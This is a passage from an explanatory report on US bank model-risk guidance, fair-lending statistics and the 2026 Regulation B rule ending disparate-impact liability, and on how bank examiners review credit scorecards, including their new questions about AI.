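Under SR 26-2, banks also decide how much effort to spend on each model by considering its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk depends on the model's assumptions and rises with greater complexity and weaker data. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the model and what the model is used for. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to list it, monitor its performance, and notice if it becomes more important. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce validators, but the bank considers only how important the model is to itself. A trial scorecard for $20 million of loans hardly matters to a bank with $400 billion in assets, but it matters a good deal to the few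 thousand people who apply.

The agencies also changed their approach to independence, and now hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the agencies had already told banks in 2011 to judge independence by actions and outcomes, and in the 2026 text they still expect reviewers to be independent enough to stay objective. But they dropped the detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. Those arrangements protect validators whose findings are unwelcome, and outsiders can check them much more easily than they can check rigour.

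### Can a regulator still object?

The agencies state in SR 26-2 that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank just for departing from the guidance, for example by keeping no inventory of its models. She would have to show that the bank broke a law or that its weak controls amounted to an unsafe or unsound practice.

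Little of this is formally new, because the regulations cited in the footnote, which the agencies adopted in 2021, already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. SR 11-7 still mattered in practice. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019), a decision by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, held that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under that act. The decision concerned Congress's right to review the document and didn't make it enforceable against banks. But banks had spent heavily on following it, according to Orrick, and industry feedback suggested that examiners had applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks.

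### The gap for generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so it may cover only part of a lending system. It still covers a boosted-tree credit model. But if a lender uses a language model to work out an applicant's income from bank statements and enters that figure into a scorecard, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model that supplied one of its most important inputs.

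In April 2026 the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published that request by early December. In November the OCC issued its own framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework sets no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

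### Was the change a good idea?

The agencies rewrote the guidance so that controls would suit a bank's size, complexity and use of models, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026). A small bank with one purchased scorecard gains less from yearly paperwork than a bank with thousands of models. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate their models every year.

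The banks' complaint was mainly about AI. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said regulators had often judged banks' AI under guidance older than the technology, and that the resulting uncertainty had held back innovation (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance*, 2026). *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, adds that the old guidance addressed the danger of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the danger of not using models. In lending, for example, a bank that keeps a crude scorecard because validating a better one is too expensive will misjudge more applicants.

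Critics object mainly to the lack of a new framework for generative AI, and less to the end of the old one. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly, but argues that the agencies removed it without putting anything in its place. SR 11-7 assumed that each model had an owner and a validator. When several AI agents work on one process, each acts on what the last one produced, so a mistake can spread before anyone notices, and no single person may be responsible for it. The OCC's November framework has since filled part of the gap in guidance, but only for the banks it supervises.

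The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The London Whale case gives both sides some support. JPMorgan had a separate review group and still approved a bad model, which fits the agencies' view that rigour matters more than structure. But the agencies cut passages on back-testing VaR, verifying computer code and comparing a model with benchmarks, as Orrick notes, and JPMorgan's reviewers fell short on basic checks of this kind. JPMorgan's traders would also have claimed an "urgent business need", which the agencies now accept may justify using a model before validation is complete, provided that the bank limits its use or monitors it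 more closely.

The rewrite probably changes little at first for large banks that already have good validators. The risk is greater at a bank that wants to cut costs, because its validators can no longer point to a yearly deadline or a rule about reporting lines when a manager asks them to approve something quickly.

### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada have moved the other way. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published its principles, SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The British definition of a model covers outputs in words as well as numbers, so it is easier to apply to a language model. The regulator also asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based systems that don't count as models, whereas the US agencies left fixed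 rules out. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

Canada's bank and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks and explicitly covers AI and machine learning. A Canadian bank that uses a language model in lending will therefore have to include it in the same inventory and validation system as its scorecards.

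## How is discrimination in a credit model measured, and when is it unlawful?

Fair-lending analysts compare a scorecard's results for men and women, or for Black and white applicants. A gap between groups isn't automatically illegal. Disparate treatment is when a lender treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact is when a neutral rule or model harms one group more without sufficient justification. The CFPB's credit regulation now recognises only disparate treatment, but other laws still cover disparate impact, so many lenders need to compare results across groups.

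### Comparing approval rates

Suppose 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people apply for the same card from an invented lender, which approves 600 of the white applicants and 420 of the Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the comparison group:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

The analyst then checks whether luck could explain the gap. If approval had nothing to do with race, both groups would share an underlying approval rate of about 51 percent, and samples of this size would usually differ by only two or three points. The z-score measures the gap in standard errors, the typical size of a chance difference:

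z = (0.60 − 0.42) ÷ √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.18 ÷ 0.0224 ≈ 8

Chance alone produces a gap of two standard errors or more about one time in 20, and a gap of eight almost never. The lender's decisions are therefore related to race in some way, but the z-score does not show why.

The usual benchmark for the ratio comes from hiring guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, a hiring rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact. Fair-lending analysts borrowed the figure, although no federal credit statute contains it.

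The benchmark works badly for very small and very large lenders. A lender that approves 6 of 10 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants has a ratio of 0.67, but its z-score is only 0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A lender that approves 60 percent of 100,000 white applicants and 57 percent of 100,000 Black applicants has a ratio of 0.95 and a z-score above 13. It passes the benchmark easily, even though it refused 3,000 more Black applicants than it would have at the white approval rate.

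The result also depends on whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98 percent of one group and 95 percent of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.97, but the lender refuses the second group two and a half times as often as the first.

### Scores and cut-offs

An approval rate reflects both the model and the lender's cut-off. To look at the model alone, an analyst can use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread within a group. If white applicants average 700, Black applicants average 670 and the standard deviation is 60, the result is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. Statisticians conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

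If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the same difference of 0.5 leads to very different approval ratios:

| Cut-off | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 89% | 77% | 0.86 |
| 685 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 745 | 23% | 11% | 0.47 |

A lender could cross the four-fifths benchmark in either direction without changing its model. A lender that approves few applicants will also tend to have a worse ratio than one that uses the same scorecard but approves many.

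### Comparing similar applicants

The two groups may differ in ways that matter to any lender. Suppose the lender with the 0.70 ratio pays close attention to debt:

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 525 of 700 (75%) | 255 of 340 (75%) |
| High debt | 75 of 300 (25%) | 165 of 660 (25%) |
| All | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

Among people with similar debts, the lender approves both groups at the same rate. The whole gap in approval rates arises because a larger share of the Black applicants have high debts.

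With many factors, an analyst would use a regression instead of a table:

ln(odds of approval) = a + b × group + c₁ × debt + c₂ × income + …

"Group" is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and b measures the gap between Black and white applicants who are alike in every other listed factor. In the example, b is zero.

Whether to control for a variable depends on what the analyst is trying to find out. If loan officers make the decisions, she may want to know whether they treated similar people alike, so controlling for debt makes sense. But if critics object to the debt rule itself, controlling for debt assumes that the rule is justified.

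The problem is worse for an automated model because it gives the same score to any two people with identical inputs. A regression that properly controls for every input will therefore find no gap, however unequal the results. This makes regression controls poor at detecting a model whose inputs stand in for race, although they are good at detecting a biased loan officer.

### Estimating race from a name and address

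These calculations require the lender to know each applicant's race. Mortgage lenders have to collect it, but Regulation B generally forbids other lenders from asking. Those other lenders and their regulators usually estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health data.

The estimate starts with the applicant's surname, because the Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of people with each common surname. Suppose 40 percent of people with her surname are Black and 60 percent are white. Her address then adjusts the estimate. Suppose a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live on her block. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives:

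P(Black | surname and block) = (0.40 × 4) ÷ (0.40 × 4 + 0.60 × 1) = 1.6 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 0.73

The lender can count her as Black if 73 percent is above some threshold. Or it can count her as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one, and add up these fractions across all its applicants.

BISG has several known weaknesses. The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race. The census describes everyone on a block, but the people who apply for a particular loan may be richer or whiter than their neighbours. The surname list leaves out names with fewer than 100 bearers, and a woman who takes her husband's surname may be assigned a misleading probability of belonging to a given race.

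In 2014 the CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applicants who had reported their race. It was more accurate than surname or address alone, but it overcounted Black applicants. The same year, in a study for a lenders' trade association, Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane found that an 80 percent threshold correctly identified fewer than a quarter of Black borrowers.

These errors can hide a gap or exaggerate it. Suppose the lender counts everyone with an estimated 73 percent chance of being Black as Black. About 27 percent of them will be white, and if the lender approves those applicants at the usual white rate of 60 percent, the measured Black approval rate rises from 42 to about 47 percent, which narrows the gap. But white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods may be poorer than other white applicants, and the Black people elsewhere whom the threshold misses may be richer than those it catches.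 Both errors would widen the measured gap. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues, in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), found that thresholds overstated the gap in mortgage data for this kind of reason.

BISG is therefore better for deciding where to investigate than for measuring the exact harm, and it is a poor way to infer an individual's race.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

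A model with a large gap may still predict default well. The lender's next step is to find out whether a different model could predict about as well with a smaller gap. Lawyers and statisticians call such a model a less discriminatory alternative.

The search is possible because many different models can fit the same credit records almost equally well. Two boosted-tree models with slightly different settings might have the same overall accuracy and still disagree about thousands of applicants. A developer can train hundreds of candidates by changing the inputs, the settings or the sample of past borrowers. She can also build the gap into the training itself, so that the computer looks for the model with the smallest value of:

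prediction error + λ × gap between groups

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ trades more accuracy for a narrower gap. She needs data on race, or BISG estimates, to measure the gap during training, but the finished model doesn't use race as an input.

The developer then compares the candidates on borrowers she held back. In this invented example, accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one:

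| Model | Accuracy | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.780 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.781 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.778 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.751 | 0.92 |

Model A is better on both measures, so the lender would struggle to justify keeping its current model. Model B is slightly less accurate but has a much smaller gap, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it serves the lender comparably well. Model C probably costs the lender too much in bad loans.

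In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Logan Koepke, Pauline Kim and colleagues argue that less discriminatory alternatives will almost always exist because so many models perform about equally well. They conclude that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for these alternatives before using a model. A rejected applicant can hardly do the search herself because she lacks the lender's data and computers. Their argument makes it likely that a first model can be improved, but it doesn't establish by how much for a particular lender.

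*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines the limits of searching for a less discriminatory model. An analyst can almost always find a model that would have done better on a fixed set of past applicants, but it may not do better on the next set. The best of 1,000 models will have done well partly because of chance, so the lender should check its choice on fresh data.

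Even a model that predicted every loan correctly could fail the four-fifths benchmark. If 70 percent of one group would repay and 50 percent of another, the model would approve exactly those shares, for a ratio of 0.71, and it could pass only by making mistakes. Finding the model with the smallest gap at a given level of accuracy is also computationally hard in general, and no known method is guaranteed to do it quickly. However, Laufer and his co-authors found that simple searches that need little computation often work well in practice. So although a lender can't promise to find the best alternative, it has little excuse for not looking for a better one.

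A smaller gap doesn't necessarily help anyone. The lender in the first example could raise its ratio from 0.70 to 0.84 by approving 500 white applicants instead of 600, without approving any more Black applicants. It could also approve more Black applicants who then default and damage their credit records. An analyst should compare the ratios and also check how many people in each group gain a loan they can repay.

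*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a formal test for whether a better alternative to a lender's model exists. The alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better on at least one of these counts. Model B in the table would not qualify if it lost any accuracy for either group. The test assumes that no such alternative exists and checks whether a limited sample provides enough evidence to reject that assumption. A lender that passes has shown only that the sample contains too little evidence of a better model. "Selective labels" refers to the problem that lenders see repayment only from people they accepted.

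### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Disparate impact entered US law through employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break the Civil Rights Act by requiring diplomas and test scores that kept out Black workers and had little to do with the job, even if it did not intend to discriminate.

Courts developed a test with three steps that pass the burden of proof between the parties:

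1. The person suing (the plaintiff) shows that a particular policy harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The defendant shows that the policy serves a legitimate need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would serve that need.

Courts differ on whether the burden returns to the plaintiff at the third step, according to *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), an account of the housing rules by the law firm Nixon Peabody.

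A ratio of 0.70 and a z-score of 8 would help the plaintiff at the first of these steps. The lender would answer with evidence that its model predicts default, and the plaintiff would then offer Model A. Under Regulation B's old commentary, a lender could justify a practice only if it met a legitimate business need and no practice with a less unequal effect could reasonably meet that need as well. Its example was a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men but would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness.

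### How the effects test left Regulation B

Regulation B called disparate impact the "effects test". The Federal Reserve, then responsible for the regulation, added the test in 1977, and the wording stayed largely the same until 2026, according to NCLC.

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include it, and to review pending investigations, lawsuits and court settlements that relied on it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The order couldn't repeal a statute, but it could change how agencies interpreted and enforced one.

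That November, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the rule unchanged and published it on April 22, 2026 (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The rule took effect on July 21.

Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. Neutral criteria break the rule only if they are proxies for a protected characteristic and someone "designed or applied" them intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic. The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups.

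The intent requirement matters a great deal for complex models. A developer who includes postcodes to keep out Black applicants still breaks the law, but the new rule doesn't cover a model that infers much the same information from shopping habits and phone records without anyone intending it to. Opponents raised this problem, particularly for AI. The CFPB replied that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that would expand access to credit, and that Congress had in any case made the choice.

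### What the statute says and what Congress meant

The CFPB relied mainly on the statute's wording. The act makes it illegal to "discriminate against any applicant" "on the basis of" a protected characteristic. By contrast, the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and federal employment laws cover practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. The Supreme Court treated those phrases as referring to an action's consequences as well as its motive. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), justices read one paragraph of the age discrimination law as covering disparate impact because it had such a phrase, and a neighbouring paragraph as covering only disparate treatment because it lacked one.

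The strongest precedent against the bureau's position is *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court extended its ruling to section 805(a), which bans discrimination in home loans but does not mention effects. The bureau answered that section 805 also protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if the section covered only disparate treatment. The credit act's exemptions, by contrast, let lenders do things that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a statistically sound scoring system.

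The bureau also said that the threat of liability encourages lenders to choose policies based on their racial outcomes, which it considered contrary to the act's purpose and possibly unconstitutional.

Critics relied mainly on the act's legislative history. Before the 1974 law passed, a witness warned a subcommittee that defining discrimination as an "invidious distinction" might limit it to intentional acts, and the subcommittee dropped the definition. When Congress added race and other characteristics in 1976, the Senate committee's report said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and named *Griggs* as a guide. A House report also supported disparate-impact claims. Some House members objected that victims of disparate impact wouldn't get punitive damages, which makes sense only if they thought the act covered disparate impact.

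The Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into Regulation B within a year of the 1976 law. In 1995 and 1997, Congress rejected bills that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. Critics also note that the act makes "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional" a factor in punitive damages, which they say implies that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replied that the phrase could refer to degrees of intent.

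The bureau argues that the Supreme Court has never found disparate-impact liability based on legislative history alone. Some supporters of the rule also objected that the 1976 reports came two years after Congress wrote the ban on discrimination, but this is a weaker argument because Congress re-enacted the whole act in 1976.

So the dispute depends mostly on whether "discriminate" and "on the basis of" are clear by themselves. If they are, the committee reports can't change their meaning. If they are ambiguous, the legislative history strongly favours the critics, and the bureau accepted that this history would then carry more weight.

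The Supreme Court has not decided whether the act covers disparate impact in credit. Two federal appeals courts found that it does, though a higher court later set aside one of those decisions on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed that it does without deciding. The bureau considers their reasoning thin. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a court could reject the bureau's new interpretation. Even then, the act protects lenders that followed an official rule in good faith before a court struck it down.

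Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's final rule on Regulation B. In May 2026, two non-profit fair-lending groups and two consultancies sued in Washington, D.C. (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026). They claim that the rule is contrary to law, that the bureau didn't follow the required procedures, and that the acting director's appointment makes the rule invalid, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second case in federal court in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for NCLC, which represents them. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

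### What is still illegal

Disparate treatment remains illegal for every kind of credit. Statistics can help prove it, for example by showing that a lender applies a debt limit strictly to one group and waives it for another. Lenders asked the CFPB to declare that a statistical imbalance alone could never prove disparate treatment, but the agency left that question to the courts.

Home loans have further protection under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act. After *Inclusive Communities*, a rejected mortgage applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under that Act, but the Supreme Court insisted on safeguards. She has to show that a particular policy caused the difference in approval rates, because the difference alone isn't enough.

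The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) put the three-step test into its regulations in 2013. In January 2026, it proposed removing those regulations and leaving the matter to the courts (HUD, 2026). In August, HUD issued a supplementary notice reopening comments for 60 days, but only on a related plan to drop disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal housing money (HUD, 2026). The removal was still a proposal at that point. If HUD completes it, mortgage lenders will lose a federal statement of how the test works, but the Supreme Court's ruling will still bind them.

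Federal agencies are unlikely to bring many disparate-impact cases for now. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing these claims in August. That leaves private plaintiffs and the states to bring them.

In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They consider disparate-impact protections still enforceable and list loans among the areas that civil rights laws cover. By early September, California's legislature had passed a bill to strengthen the state's enforcement in lending and housing, according to Place's *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026). However, Executive Order 14281 also tells the US attorney general to consider whether federal authority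 overrides state laws on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

The same scorecard can therefore be lawful for one loan and unlawful for another. If a lender uses it for credit cards and it approves Black applicants at 70 percent of the rate for white applicants, the CFPB won't treat the gap as discrimination if nobody intended it. If the lender uses the scorecard for mortgages, a plaintiff can sue under the Fair Housing Act and offer Model A as evidence. Some states' laws may also cover the credit card.

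Lenders that operate nationally have good reason to keep measuring gaps and looking for alternatives, but doing so now carries some legal risk. The CFPB argued that lenders who change their policies to reduce racial disparities may treat people differently because of race. Choosing Model A over the current model isn't obviously disparate treatment, since Model A scores everyone by the same formula without using race, but the developer did look at racial results when she chose it. Lenders asked the bureau to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying the answer would be too detailed for a regulation.

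## What does a bank examiner do?

A bank examiner checks whether a bank follows the law and its own policies, and whether any weaknesses could threaten it. The OCC, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators wrote a shared method for examining lending discrimination, the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009). Several agencies have since changed their manuals, but the 2009 text still describes well how an examination runs.

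Suppose an OCC examiner visits a bank with $6 billion in assets that uses a scorecard to decide on home-improvement loans. The cut-off score is 660, though loan officers can override the result. Because these are home loans, the bank has to record each applicant's race.

### Choosing what to examine

The examiner can't check every loan, so she divides the bank's lending into "focal points". Each combines a loan product, a market, an office that makes decisions, a period and two groups to compare. One focal point might be Black and white applicants for home-improvement loans at the bank's Cleveland office over the past year.

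She then looks for signs of risk, such as large gaps in refusal rates, slower processing for one group, complaints, vague lending standards, and pay that depends on how many loans an officer approves. Frequent scorecard overrides are also a sign, especially if nobody has told staff when to make them. She also considers how reliable the data are and how many people a problem could affect. At this bank, officers override the scorecard in 9 percent of cases and have no written rule for doing so, so she chooses the home-improvement loans.

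If an office refused fewer than five applicants from a racial group, the examiner would normally look at something else. But she might still investigate if the office had approved almost all of its 100 white applicants and refused all four Black applicants.

Choosing what to examine by risk makes good use of a small staff, but a problem that produces no complaints and no obvious gap can go unexamined for years. Few applicants complain about a refusal they have no reason to suspect.

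### Documents and interviews

The examiner sends the bank a request for documents before she arrives. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* (2009) lists what to get for each scorecard:

- every variable it uses and the values each can take
- the cut-offs, and the reasons for choosing or changing them
- who built it, and which borrowers they built it on
- monitoring reports, and any revalidation or recalibration
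- the number of overrides in each direction
- the method for choosing the reasons in refusal letters

The examiner compares the bank's method for choosing the reasons in its denial letters with the methods in Regulation B's official commentary. Checking the method is efficient because a faulty one could put the wrong reason in thousands of letters.

Validation reports show the examiner what the bank's own reviewers found, and she can ask what managers did about it. She now has fewer official standards to compare the reports with, because the OCC withdrew the model risk booklet from its examiner handbook when it adopted SR 26-2 in April 2026. In an earlier bulletin for community banks, the OCC (2025) promised not to criticise a bank solely for how often or how widely it validates its models, if the bank's choice was reasonable.

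Interviews help the examiner find out whether staff follow the written policies. A manual may require a manager to approve every override, but loan officers may say they approve their own. What staff say to customers can also be evidence. In one example from the procedures, a loan officer tells a customer that the bank doesn't like making mortgages to Native Americans but has to comply with the law. The remark breaks the Fair Housing Act even if the bank never acts on that preference.

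The examiner can't see everything. If the bank has studied its own lending using existing loan files, it must share the results. But if it created new data to test itself, for instance by sending in people who posed as borrowers, the results are legally privileged and she shouldn't ask for them. The bank loses the privilege if it volunteers the results. The privilege encourages banks to look for discrimination, but it also lets them keep some of what they find from their regulator.

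Before analysing anything, the examiner compares a sample of entries in the bank's loan register with the original files. If she finds serious errors, she may have to wait for the bank to correct the register.

### Comparing matched applicants

The examiner draws one sample of Black applicants the bank refused and another of white applicants it approved. If there were 140 such refusals and 900 such approvals in the past year, she must sample at least 51 refusals and 100 approvals under the tables in the appendix. She can take more if the risk looks high, or stay near the minimum if the bank has a strong compliance programme. She also includes every override.

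She then sets aside the applicants who were clearly qualified or clearly unqualified. The agencies have found that discrimination is more likely in the marginal cases, where officers have more room for judgement and can choose how much help to give. An officer might invite one applicant to explain an old debt and refuse another without asking.

The examiner has to adjust for help that a bank gives one applicant but not another. In an example from the procedures, a bank counts an approved applicant's short-term overtime as income, which lowers his ratio of debt payments to income to 42 percent. A refused applicant from a protected group has a ratio of 46 percent, but it would be 41 percent if the bank had counted her overtime too. The examiner should use 41 percent, which makes the refused applicant better qualified than the approved one.

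For each reason for refusal, the examiner ranks the refused Black applicants by how close they came to qualifying. She begins with the closest, called the "benchmark". If the bank approved a white applicant who was no better qualified on that point, she records an "overlap" for the bank to explain.

When a bank uses a scorecard, she concentrates on overrides. A low-side override approves someone who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override refuses someone who scored above it. Suppose she finds these five files:

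| Applicant | Race | Score | Years as a customer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | 634 | 11 | Approved as a long-standing customer |
| B | White | 648 | 9 | Approved as a long-standing customer |
| C | Black | 655 | 14 | Refused |
| D | Black | 641 | 12 | Refused |
| E | Black | 651 | 1 | Refused |

The lowest-scoring white applicant to benefit from an override had 634 points. So the examiner reviews every Black applicant who scored 634 or more and was refused, and checks whether the reason for the override also applied to them. The reason applied to C and D, who had been customers for longer than A and B, but not to E.

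Two cases could be mistakes, so she enlarges the sample to see whether there is a pattern. At lenders that use credit scoring or make many home loans, an agency may instead run a regression on the bank's records. In *Revised FFIEC Fair Lending Examination Procedures and Use of Specialized Examination Techniques* (2009), the Federal Reserve sent its examiners the procedures and offered them supplementary analyses by staff in Washington.

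Comparing matched files, like using regression controls, works better for detecting a biased loan officer than for detecting a scorecard whose inputs stand in for race. Even in 2009, the agencies didn't ask examiners to plan their work around disparate impact, and examiners who had doubts about a scoring formula were supposed to consult specialists.

Under the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025), examiners stopped examining banks for disparate impact in July 2025. They no longer request or review a bank's own analysis of that risk, though they still examine for disparate treatment. The FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, removed disparate impact from their manuals in August and September 2025, according to a letter to the agencies published by the Senate Banking Committee. A bank that allows no overrides could therefore pass the file comparison easily,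 no matter how unequal its scorecard's results are.

### The bank's explanation

The examiner lets managers explain each apparent violation before she reaches a conclusion. She writes down all their answers, including those they later abandon, and checks them against the files.

If managers say that the bank favours long-standing customers, they should be able to show that Black customers have benefited too. If they say a decision was close, the examiner can accept that for applicants with different strengths but not for identical ones. She should be sceptical of a "gut feeling", which may come from a stereotype, and ask what specific fact prompted it. She also shouldn't make excuses for the bank, because a poor credit record in someone's file explains a refusal only if the loan officer relied on it at the time.

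Some explanations are hard to disprove. Suppose a manager says that the officer who refused C and D misunderstood the override policy. The examiner asks the bank for examples of white applicants harmed by the same mistake. Even if the bank can't produce any, she must find no violation under the appendix as long as the mistake was reasonable.

At an exit meeting, she tells managers what she expects to report. The agency then sends its findings to the bank in writing.

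### From a comment to a lawsuit

An examiner's mildest criticism is a "supervisory observation", a comment that the bank does not have to act on. Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026) describes the standard that the OCC and the FDIC now have for these observations.

A "matter requiring attention", or MRA, is more serious. It is a written finding that the bank has a deficiency it needs to fix, and examiners later check whether the bank has fixed it. An MRA isn't a legal order, but the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours limiting examiners' discretion, says MRAs often work as mandates in practice. A bank that ignores one can expect stronger measures.

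Regulators also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its financial condition and management, and give a separate rating for compliance with consumer law. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and delay a merger.

A regulator can then take enforcement action by issuing orders, imposing fines or banning individuals from banking. To do so, it usually has to show that the bank broke a law or engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice".

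Bank regulators must sometimes refer discrimination cases to the Justice Department. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a referral when the regulator has reason to believe that a lender illegally refused or discouraged applicants as a "pattern or practice". The refusals of C and D might not be enough, but 20 similar refusals across several branches could be. The Justice Department can then sue or leave the matter to the regulator.

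### Why findings are confidential

Examination reports, ratings and MRAs are confidential, and a bank generally can't publish its own. Formal enforcement orders are usually public.

Secrecy matters partly because banks depend on confidence. If depositors heard that examiners doubted a bank's loan models, they might withdraw their money and turn a fixable problem into a failure. Secrecy also helps managers to be frank. A bank that expected its rivals and opponents in court to read its validation reports would probably write less in them.

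Examiners need very sensitive material to do their work, which creates a security risk. In *Examinations* (2026), the OCC announced a joint statement by the three federal bank regulators on how to limit the collection and storage of such material. The regulators also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours of a serious breach involving confidential supervisory information.

Secrecy mostly harms outsiders. Applicant C may never learn that an examiner found the bank had treated her worse than a white customer with a lower score. Other lenders that bought the same scorecard don't hear about its faults. Researchers can't see what examiners found or missed, which makes it hard to judge how well examination works.

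Secrecy also gives banks a reason to complain, since they can't easily argue in public against a finding they think is wrong. They couldn't read the OCC's manual on MRAs until the agency first published it in August 2026, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

### Examining newer AI

By June 2026, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. They asked whether a bank could shut an AI system down and whether the system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits. They also asked whether AI suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's standards. The questions were reportedly meant only to help regulators understand how banks use AI.

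By October, three US regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, most of them small. In September 2026 their umbrella group published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when inspecting banks' AI (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

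On November 4, the OCC gave its own examiners a framework, Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC calls the technology "super intelligence" where earlier documents said "artificial intelligence", following Executive Order 14434, so the term includes ordinary AI systems that banks already use. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out. It has sixteen components grouped into six pillars, and two of the components appear under two pillars:

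| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank allows the system to do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality |
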